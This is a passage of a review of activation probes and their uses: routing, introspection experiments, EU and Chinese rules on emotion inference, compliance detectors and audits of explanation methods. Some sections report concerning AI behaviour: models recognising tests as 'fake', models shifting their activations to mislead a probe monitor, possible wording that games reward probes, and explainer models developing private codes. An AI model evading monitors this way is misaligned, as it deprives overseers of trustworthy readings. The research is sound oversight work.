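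The test gave the probe some disadvantages. The probe read one token in the last layer, before the tool call began, while entropy covers the tokens of the call itself. The training data for all three models totalled only 1,027 steps, and most of the predictions came from separate probes for each step of a task. The comparison also left out 311 cases in which the agent should have called a tool and didn't. A probe might still be useful in these cases, where entropy can't be used because there are no tool-call tokens to measure. Bhandari and Lingthep don't show that activations lack information about tool errors, but anyone who proposes a probe for an agent should first check whether it beats entropy, which takes almost no extra compute.

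Agreement among sampled answers can be just as hard for a probe to beat. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a type of model that runs the same layers several times. When answers were scored using a probe and surface features such as length, the top-scoring 70% were 92.6% accurate, compared with 88.4% when only surface features were used. But a probe that read the activations before the answer added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how many of four sampled answers agreed. Sampling four answers takes longer than reading a probe, so the probe could still be useful when speed matters.

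### Feeding the reading back

An auxiliary head sends its output to the software running the model, so it doesn't by itself give the model access to its own reasoning. The model receives the reading only if a developer sends it back as text or uses it in training. More often, the software applies a routing rule to the reading, which changes what happens next without passing the reading to the model.

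Ashok and May's early exit is one such rule. Obeso and colleagues tested another, which stops the reply and prints "I don't know" as soon as any token scores above a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally tried to answer about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Ni and colleagues used their scores to choose between solutions. Their software keeps five partial solutions, samples five next steps for each, and continues with the five highest-scoring of the 25.

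Other changes to a model can interfere with routing. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and Qin (2026) edited a frozen model's activations to help it use the evidence in a text, and used a separate direction to decide whether the text contained an answer. The edit degraded the activations used for this decision. They largely solved the problem, and on one dataset a small model's share of correct decisions, counting both right answers and justified abstentions, rose from 0.38 to about 0.75.

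*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes both to correct a model's answers and to train it. Researchers at the company Goodfire trained probes on Gemma-3-12B to find factual claims in its answers and estimate whether each was false. When a claim looked doubtful, the software prompted the model separately to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The researchers combined these scores with ratings for clarity and relevance to form the reward in reinforcement learning. They ran the reward probes on the original model's activations, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, although it could still learn wording that the probes overrate.

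The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model, with no extra training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% when the software flagged its claims and inserted its corrections, so text feedback alone produced a large part of the effect.

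Training a head can also change a model's behaviour without any reward. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models with lightly restrained adapters became more willing to admit uncertainty, but they describe this as anecdotal.

A developer could also give the model the probability itself. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a test in which the prompt states how likely an answer is to be correct, from 20% to 95%, and the model must give the answer or abstain. The researchers chose these probabilities, so the test measures whether a model can act on a stated probability, not whether a head's estimate would help it.

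The model in Prasad and colleagues' system receives only a notice that one of its claims looks doubtful, which a user could also have typed. None of these studies tested a model that receives continuous information about its own activations while it reasons.

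## What a probe can read and what the model can report

A developer who wants to know what a model's activations contain can also ask the model. A self-report needs no training data, and it can cover things for which nobody has trained a probe. But models have learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so they can give a convincing account of their own processing whether or not it is true. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, one of which responds to sums near 92. When researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described steps it had not used.

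Checking a self-report requires knowing the right answer. Researchers usually arrange this by changing the activations themselves and asking the model what changed.

### One altered sentence out of nine

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested a model and a probe on the same question. They used OLMo 3, whose developers have published its weights from every stage of training. In each prompt, they listed nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", warned that something might alter the model's internal processing of them, and asked for the number of the altered sentence.

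The researchers choose one sentence and add a vector to the model's activations there. This is called injection, and it is the same operation as steering:

```
h′ = h + α · r · v      for every token of the chosen sentence
```

v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, r is about 2.5, so a strength of 4 would add a vector of length 10. Half of the prompts used a direction for a concept such as "volcanoes", and the other half used a random direction.

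The model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 that it scores highest, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe reads the activation at the same final token, in layer 24 of 64, and the researchers trained it on 288 labelled trials. These results are for the version with 32 billion weights at a strength of 4. The released base model has had no training as an assistant.

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
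|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

A probe can easily decode the location long before the model can report it. But at 8.4 billion tokens the model had completed only 1,000 of the 656,000 steps in its first stage of training, so it may not have been able to follow the question. The probe also learned from labelled trials, while the model had to answer without examples.

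The released model reports the location well only under some conditions. Rubin and colleagues used injection at layer 0 with a strength of 4 for the main comparison because the model scored best with those settings. With the injection at layer 6, the probe was right and the model wrong in at least 45% of trials. Testing only one of these layers would therefore give a misleading estimate of what the model can report, too low at layer 6 and too high at layer 0.

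A probe can also partly decode the location before the model has had any training. When OLMo had its random starting weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In three other untrained networks, the researchers left out the instructions and the question, doubled the injection strength, and read the activations after the list. The probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when they injected nothing.

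An untrained network has learned nothing about itself, so this trace must come from the architecture. Attention carries a large disturbance in one sentence to the tokens that follow. When the researchers blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence, the trace disappeared.

This makes success on the task weak evidence that a model has general access to its own computation. A model could succeed just by converting one strong, easily read trace into a digit, even if it couldn't report how it added two numbers or why it refused a request. A researcher who had devised a similar test drew a stronger conclusion in a comment on the LessWrong post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, arguing that a correct answer must imply "genuine access" to internal states. Rubin and colleagues don't rule out introspection, since a probe can show that an easy solution exists but not whether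 the model uses it.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that he might inject a "thought", then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. When he injected a direction computed from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. When the injection used a suitable layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

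Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria before he counts it as introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy: the report is true.
2. Grounding: the report depends on the internal state, and would change if the state did.
3. Internality: the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

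The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If an injection makes a model likely to say "love" and someone asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about its own state. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, because answering "yes" takes a step beyond naming the injected concept. He regards this as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. The OLMo model can meet the first three because its answer is often right, depends on the injection and comes before it has written anything.

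In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected a "bread" direction into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the output was its own. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that the details models add to a correct report may be made up.

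Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without being able to identify it. The models often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35.

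The researchers then injected the concept only while the model read the prompt, not while it replied. The detection rate barely changed, but at later layers the model named the concept much less often. In the original test, the injection therefore probably produced some of the correct names by pushing the reply towards the concept after the model had reported a disturbance.

Even detection may be less specific than it seems. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but they injected nothing. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, which are closed. In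 a separate experiment, Lindsey's models could repeat a sentence correctly while also reporting a concept injected over the same words, so they have some ability to separate injections from text.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report that models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives on unaltered prompts. Detection was strongest in models trained as assistants, and they conclude that this later training largely brings out the ability. OLMo located injections well without it, but choosing among nine sentences is a different task from deciding whether an injection happened at all. Rubin and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because Hahami and colleagues had shown that injections can push a model towards answering "yes".

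### Reporting a position along a probe's direction

Ji-An and colleagues ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through Llama and Qwen models without altering the activations. They measured each sentence's activation along a chosen direction and labelled the sentence 0 or 1 based on the result. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. They did not explain the labels, so the model had to learn from the examples what the labels measured.

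Llama-3.1-8B did best when the direction came from a probe for morality. It also did well on the main directions along which its activations varied, and less well on minor ones. Its accuracy was well below the theoretical maximum for every kind of direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their activations contain.

The labels come from activations, but a model may not need its activations to predict them. The dataset has one sentence about telling a crying baby "I loved her" and another about telling her "I hated her". If the first is labelled 0 and the second 1, the model can learn that 1 means bad behaviour.

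Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they trained the morality probe on randomly shuffled labels, which gave a direction with no clear meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This result isn't decisive, because Ji-An and colleagues also expect models to have trouble reporting meaningless directions. The second test is more damaging because, for the directions of greatest variation, classifiers using only the starting word representations, before the model had processed the sentence, matched or beat the model's own answers.

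The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). Models in that study had to report how strongly a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, prevailed internally over a false claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the starting representations of just two words, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama-3-70B, the probe scored 50% and 55% on the study's two measures, compared with 46% and 54% for the model itself. However, when the original study altered the activations, the reports changed, which is better evidence than accuracy alone.

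### How an injection becomes an answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a model produce such a report. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none of them, and the model could answer with a position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

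| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The labels also affected the results a lot. When the researchers labeled the positions with digits in a shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had no injection.

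An attention module contains many attention heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel and are unrelated to auxiliary heads. Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help select the position.

To separate the two roles, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs in an unaltered run with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers instead set the gate heads back to normal in runs with an injection, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

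A model can therefore represent the location of an injection and still deny that anything happened. This may also help explain why Zou's models named the position less often than chance when given random directions of the same size as the concepts, while OLMo still located 33% of random injections at layer 6. OLMo had to choose a sentence, but Zou's models could answer "none".

### What a model is ready to say

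A model may represent something in a form that it can't easily put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding what it can put into words, which they call the Jacobian lens. It requires no labelled examples of the concepts. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would change the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

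```
J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))
```

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises the score for "trick" by 0.02 in one context and by 0.04 in another. The effect per unit is 2 in the first context and 4 in the second, so the average is 3. Averaging is meant to find what the model could output in many situations and to leave out effects specific to a single prompt.

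When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In tests of the model's behaviour, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

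The representations the lens finds are a small part of what the activations contain. A model can still write fluently when they are suppressed, but it struggles with complex internal reasoning. These representations also seem to influence behaviour outside self-reports. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

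This suggests that a probe can succeed where a self-report fails partly because the probe can read any direction that separates its training examples, whether or not the model can express it. But a word's appearance in the lens doesn't mean the model will say it when asked. The lens is also approximate. It mainly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers.

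### Two standards for introspection

The case for introspection is strongest when a model can't infer the answer from the text. In Lindsey's and Zou's experiments, the words stay the same and only the activations change, yet models report the change more often than chance. Zou and colleagues found similar circuits in three model families and could alter the reports by intervening on those circuits. Studies of behaviour also support introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour, though it did poorly with long outputs such as stories. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models were generally better than other models at predicting features of their own replies, such as the fifth word.

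Singh and colleagues accept that some of these tests require access to the model's internal workings, but they also want evidence that the model represents its own states as states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually long. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but few people would call this introspection. Similarly, a model that predicts its own reply might just run the computation that would produce the reply. Zou and colleagues reject part of this argument because they consider detecting an anomaly inside oneself a form of introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria.

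In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard more useful to a developer. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of compute or less. If that third party can read activations, the OLMo model's 89.6% would not qualify, because a probe that takes little compute reached 99.1%. But a user of a closed chatbot can't run such a probe and might still learn something from the model's answer.

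### Comparing a probe with a self-report

A probe and a self-report may agree because both are picking up the same clue in the text. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. The researchers trained small models to report the activation of a single internal unit. The reports closely matched the true values on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the value with another one, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for units in late layers. They call this causal bypass, because the model bases its report on something correlated with the activation instead of the activation itself.

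They therefore test every report on both natural and altered activations:

| Natural activations | Altered activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The report relies on a correlated clue |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects the disturbance but can't read the normal signal |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report follows the signal |

Ji-An and colleagues' reporting task covers only the first column, and the OLMo experiment covers only the second. Training on altered values as well as natural ones largely fixed the bypass and helped most on unfamiliar text. The new ability did not extend to units or layers left out of training. It also required changes to how the model processed the text, so, as with a trained head, the reports describe the model after training.

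Disagreement between a probe and a self-report can reveal errors that either would miss alone. Suppose a probe indicates that a chatbot has inferred a user is a novice, but its self-report describes her as an expert. A developer who had only the self-report would have no reason to suspect a problem, and the probe alone wouldn't show her that the chatbot gives users a false account. The developer can test which is right about the chatbot's behaviour by steering along the probe's direction. She can also check whether steering changes the self-report, which it often didn't in Cheng's study.

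A model's report is also useful when the model reports that something is unusual and nobody has a probe for it, since a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often reported correctly that there was a disturbance but misidentified its content. A developer could treat such a report as a warning and use probes or the Jacobian lens to look for the cause. She would first have to measure how often the model gives a warning when nothing is wrong, and whether an unusual prompt is enough to trigger one.

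A model might also change what the probe reads. Ji-An and colleagues showed models labelled examples, then asked them to shift their activations along the morality probe's direction. The models could do this by writing suitable sentences. They could also do it when the researchers supplied the sentence, but to a much smaller extent. Singh and colleagues think the models may only be controlling the meaning of what they write, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) warns that superficial mechanisms could explain the earlier results. Whether or not the control is superficial, the reading is misleading for a developer who relies on the probe as a monitor. Ji-An and colleagues recommend monitoring directions that models find harder to control.

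## Probes as evidence for regulators and auditors

A developer who doubts a probe's reading can check it by steering the model or training another probe. Regulators and outside auditors seldom can, because the developer controls access to the model's activations. How much they need from the developer depends partly on what the law requires of chatbots that infer things about their users.

### Emotion in typed text under EU law

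The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems. Article 3(39) defines these as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data" (quoted in European Commission, 2026). *Recital 18* (reproduced by DATUREX) lists anger, shame and satisfaction as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

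Article 5(1)(f) bans these systems at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, in DATUREX's copy, justifies the ban on the grounds that the systems are intrusive and that power is imbalanced in those settings. In other settings, the Act classifies them as high-risk, and Article 50(3) requires a company that uses one to inform the people exposed to it. That duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

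For a chatbot, most of this depends on whether the data it uses are biometric. In separate guidelines on banned practices, the Commission excludes systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. A probe that reads anger from an employee's words therefore falls outside the ban. Biometric data include keystroke patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields, so a system that infers anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing could fall under the ban.

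The duty to inform uses the same definition, so it also shouldn't cover emotion read only from typed words, or the other things that can be read from a chatbot's activations. The Commission interprets the workplace ban as including intentions, so the ban would cover probes for malicious intent if they used biometric data. The Act's rules on sorting people into categories such as age or gender also require biometric data, so they don't seem to cover a TalkTuner-style dashboard for typed conversations. A court could still disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

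Voice is a harder case than typed text. CMS gives the example of a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The ban doesn't cover this because the customers are not at work, but the duty to inform presumably applies because the system uses their voices. If a chatbot processes sound directly, its activations may represent the user's tone of voice, and a probe on them might count as emotion recognition. If separate software transcribes the speech and the model receives only the words, the reasoning about typed text seems to apply.

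Where the duty applies, the company must tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. The European Commission notes that the AI Act doesn't require the company to give reasons, and the duty as the Commission describes it doesn't include showing people what the system inferred. A user could therefore receive a valid notice and still not know that the chatbot had classified her as angry.

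The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the Act's bans can still break other laws. For inferences about users, the most relevant is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would normally include a guess about someone's mood or income that a company stores with her account. The company then needs a legal basis for making the guess and has to tell her the purpose. Stricter conditions apply to information about matters such as health and religion. It is less clear how the law treats a model's activations when a probe could read such a guess from them but nobody has used one to do so.

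### Distress and dependence under Chinese law

China takes nearly the opposite approach and requires some providers to look for signs of emotion. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other state bodies issued them over concerns that included emotional dependency and psychological harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 2, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), limits the measures to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and communication style. This covers companion chatbots but not every tool that answers questions.

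Platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). They also must not accommodate users so much that they foster dependency or addiction, as Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports. A December 2025 draft more explicitly required measurement. Providers had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence while protecting privacy, according to William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*. Even if providers aren't explicitly required to score dependence, they can hardly avoid fostering it without some way to notice it.

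None of the EU provisions above requires anyone to read activations or give a regulator access to them. The Chinese duties concern what a provider notices and does, so a provider could use a classifier that reads only the messages, or a record of how long people use the service. A probe might cost less, but emotion vectors can respond to a dangerous situation or to the tone of the model's upcoming reply instead of the user's distress. Whichever method a provider uses, a regulator would need to know how many people in crisis the method misses.

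### A compliance score from a few labelled pairs

Companies also use detectors to check whether text breaks a written rule, such as a provision of privacy law or a platform's content policy. Many are guard models, which are language models trained to classify text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors use the rule at all.

To run this test on many detectors and datasets, the researchers wanted a detector of their own that needed little compute, so they built the Internal Compliance Score (ICS). ICS is a linear probe whose direction is the difference between the mean activations for compliant and violating texts, computed from pairs with one of each. It reads the activation at a text's last token, and a higher score means that the text looks more compliant. They use additional labelled cases to choose the layer and the threshold.

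The researchers describe ICS as needing only ten labelled pairs, but in their main tests they computed the direction from 40% of the 73 to 500 pairs they had in each of 20 domains. The tests used OmniCompliance, a collection of cases that each contain a rule, a scenario and an outcome. The researchers removed the outcome because it often revealed the answer, for example by mentioning a fine.

The table compares ICS with four guard models and a prompted language model. F1 combines the share of violations a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. "Reset threshold" means the researchers chose a new threshold using ten labelled pairs.

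| Detector | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICS | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| Prompted 8B model | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |

The guards, trained to find unsafe content, caught only 8% to 22% of the violations at their original thresholds. They ranked regulatory cases much better than those rates suggest, so an auditor who tested a guard as delivered would get a very different result from one who reset its threshold first.

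ICS also had the advantage of labelled cases from the test domains. When Sadhu and colleagues left OmniCompliance out of the calibration, ICS scored 0.783, behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. When they left out each of eleven collections in turn, ICS averaged 0.728, the same as a classifier that only counts words.

### Rule blindness

Suppose a rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a detector correctly flags a case in which a company kept it for 400. If the detector still flags the case after someone removes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one, its verdict was based only on the case. Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness. It would be a serious problem if the legal limit rose to 500 days, because the detector would still flag the company even though it had done nothing wrong.

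To test ICS for this, they computed it again from scratch with different parts of the text missing or altered:

| Text given to ICS | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario and correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 |
| Scenario and shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario and rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule didn't significantly reduce the AUROC in any of the 20 domains. The result was nearly the same in four other models, although two Qwen models had small but significant drops in two domains each.

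This shows that the rule was unnecessary for these cases, but ICS might still use a rule when the answer depends on it. Many scenarios describe behaviour that almost any regulator would object to, so a lawyer could probably classify them without the rule too. A fairer test would use scenarios that are legal under one rule and illegal under another.

The researchers first wrote 208 pairs of this kind, each with one scenario, a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. The existing ICS scored 0.502, about chance level. New probes trained on such pairs seemed to solve the problem, with an AUROC of up to 0.943 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the scenario always violated the prohibitive rule, so a probe could succeed by detecting strict rules without using the scenario.

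They removed this shortcut by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, a bank may simplify its checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance. Rule A sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and rule B swaps the limits.

| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
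| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

The benchmark has 200 sets of four rule-scenario pairs. Within a set, each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so a detector has to combine the two. The labels follow mechanically from the numbers. Guessing gets all four verdicts in a set right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | All four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
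| ICS, in three models | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe trained on this benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict on a scenario under both rules. It therefore gets exactly two of the four right in every set and never all four, which explains why many scores in the last column are below chance.

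Opposite corners of the bank table share a label, so a linear probe also can't separate the violations unless the model has already compared the balance with the right limit. Llama-3.1-8B usually seems not to have made this comparison before answering, since its one-token verdicts were no better than guessing until it could write out its reasoning.

The reasoning result comes from only 40 of the 200 sets (the percentages match a total of 39, so one may be missing), and it used far more computation. Sadhu and colleagues therefore say the result shows that the benchmark can be solved but doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary.

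### A guard that cites the right clause

Guards such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify text by fixed categories and never receive the rule, so they can't follow it. Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is a better test because its developers designed it to apply whatever policy a user supplies.

LPG found the right clause, identifying its position in the list of policies 91% to 95% of the time. The researchers then took 182 violations that LPG had correctly flagged and changed the policies:

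| Change | Verdicts that became "safe" |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the permissive version | 7.1% |
| Add irrelevant policies | 2.7% |

If LPG had applied the rules, replacing them should have changed nearly all its verdicts. Removing the rule had a much larger effect than replacing it, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that removal leaves every detector's accuracy unchanged. LPG seems to respond to whether a relevant rule is present but hardly at all to what the rule allows. The cited clause is therefore poor evidence for an auditor, because the guard can cite the correct clause without basing its verdict on it.

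### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Some of these failures had stayed hidden because the usual benchmarks don't require a detector to read the rule. Sadhu and colleagues ran tests on OmniCompliance and thirteen other benchmarks, six for compliance and seven for safety. Of the seven compliance benchmarks, counting OmniCompliance, they judged four too easy for simple word-counting classifiers to be informative, and a fifth borderline.

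In DynaBench, word counts from the conversations alone reached an AUROC of 0.982. In SafePyramid, the conversation alone gave 0.500, but the words of the rule gave at least 0.90, because the label depended largely on which rule the question was about. Expert labeling didn't prevent shortcuts in AIReg-Bench either, where word counts reached 0.957, apparently because compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style.

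On the safety benchmarks, the best guard, Qwen3Guard, had an average F1 of 84.4 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for word counts. The HarmBench classifier and the small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 62.3 and 34.9, below the word counts. WildGuard averaged 79.3, but it flagged 75% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful.

Before the experiments, the researchers set a standard that ICS had to beat the best simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 OmniCompliance domains. It did so in 11. One baseline, a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews, had an average AUROC of 0.914 for regulatory violations, compared with 0.952 for ICS, so much of what ICS measures may be how bad the scenario sounds.

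ICS could still help a company decide which cases to check first. The paper's most useful contribution for auditors is the test that crosses rules with scenarios. It needs only texts and verdicts, so an auditor can run it on a closed detector without access to activations.

### Checking explanations of activations

Some developers want explanations in ordinary language instead of a score. A natural-language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description:

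```
text  = describe(h)
h′    = rebuild(text)
score = similarity of h′ and h
```

Scoring a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it requires no labels, which makes the method attractive for audits. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that a description can score well and still be full of false details. If a description mentions a mirror, for example, an auditor can change "mirror" to "lamp" and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is almost as accurate as before, the score provides no evidence that the mirror detail is correct.

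Dingeto did this for 1,517 specific claims in explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but the score measurably depended on only about 2% of the claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Most of the score came from the general subject of the text.

In experiments with invented stories and sales, where Dingeto knew what was true, the two models also developed private codes. The describing model might write "red" whenever an item was made of silver, and the rebuilding model would learn what "red" stood for. The reconstruction would work, but anyone who read the explanation would learn something false. Replacing the rebuilding model with one trained separately exposed the codes, because the new model couldn't use them.

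A probe can check such explanations against the activation. In the story experiment, Dingeto trained separate probes for the facts that an explanation could mention, and flagged a claim only when a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. Every flagged claim was false, but the monitor caught only 27 of the 733 false claims. The model encoded most of the facts too weakly for a confident reading. If the developer had reported only that the monitor never raised a false alarm, an auditor wouldn't have known that it missed 96% of the false claims.

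Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model being explained by training it with auxiliary heads so that chosen facts stay easy to decode. New probes then check the result, since the heads might work only because they were trained alongside the model. After this training, the explanations made no false claims about facts the activation could contain, and the share of claims about the chosen facts that probes could verify rose from 37% to 100%. These figures come from one invented scenario and one training run.

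The results were weaker in Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without it, and the monitor caught 93% of false claims. The explanations were less reliable than the probe that checked them, since only 44% of the chosen words they mentioned were really in the text, up from 6%.

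The method covers only facts that the developer chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than without RECAP (0.66 against 0.70). The method also can't show that the model uses those facts. Replacing the activation barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

### What an outside auditor would need

Sadhu and colleagues say that ICS is better suited to companies monitoring their own models than to outside auditors, because it requires direct access to activations. An auditor can measure a finished detector's error rates without that access, by submitting texts and recording the scores. But she needs activations to train her own probe, check for a shortcut, or remove a direction to see whether the model uses it. A provider that wants to protect its weights could run her code on its own computers and return only the results, though she would have to trust that it used the right model.

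She also needs a fixed version of everything that produces the score, including the model, probe, layer, token position, threshold and input format. The AUROC of ICS fell to 0.668 when the researchers put the rule after the scenario instead of before it. The record should also include the number format and batch size, because they affect rounding, which can change a verdict.

Test data should come from someone other than the developer and include pairs of examples that differ only in the deciding fact. The auditor and developer should agree on the baselines and the pass mark in advance. In an earlier calculation by Sadhu and colleagues, ICS passed in 13 domains, enough to meet their standard. Their software had accidentally left out the film-review baseline, and a rounding error had turned one narrow failure into a pass. Correcting both errors reduced the count to the 11 they reported. A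 company with a product to certify would have less reason to look for such mistakes.

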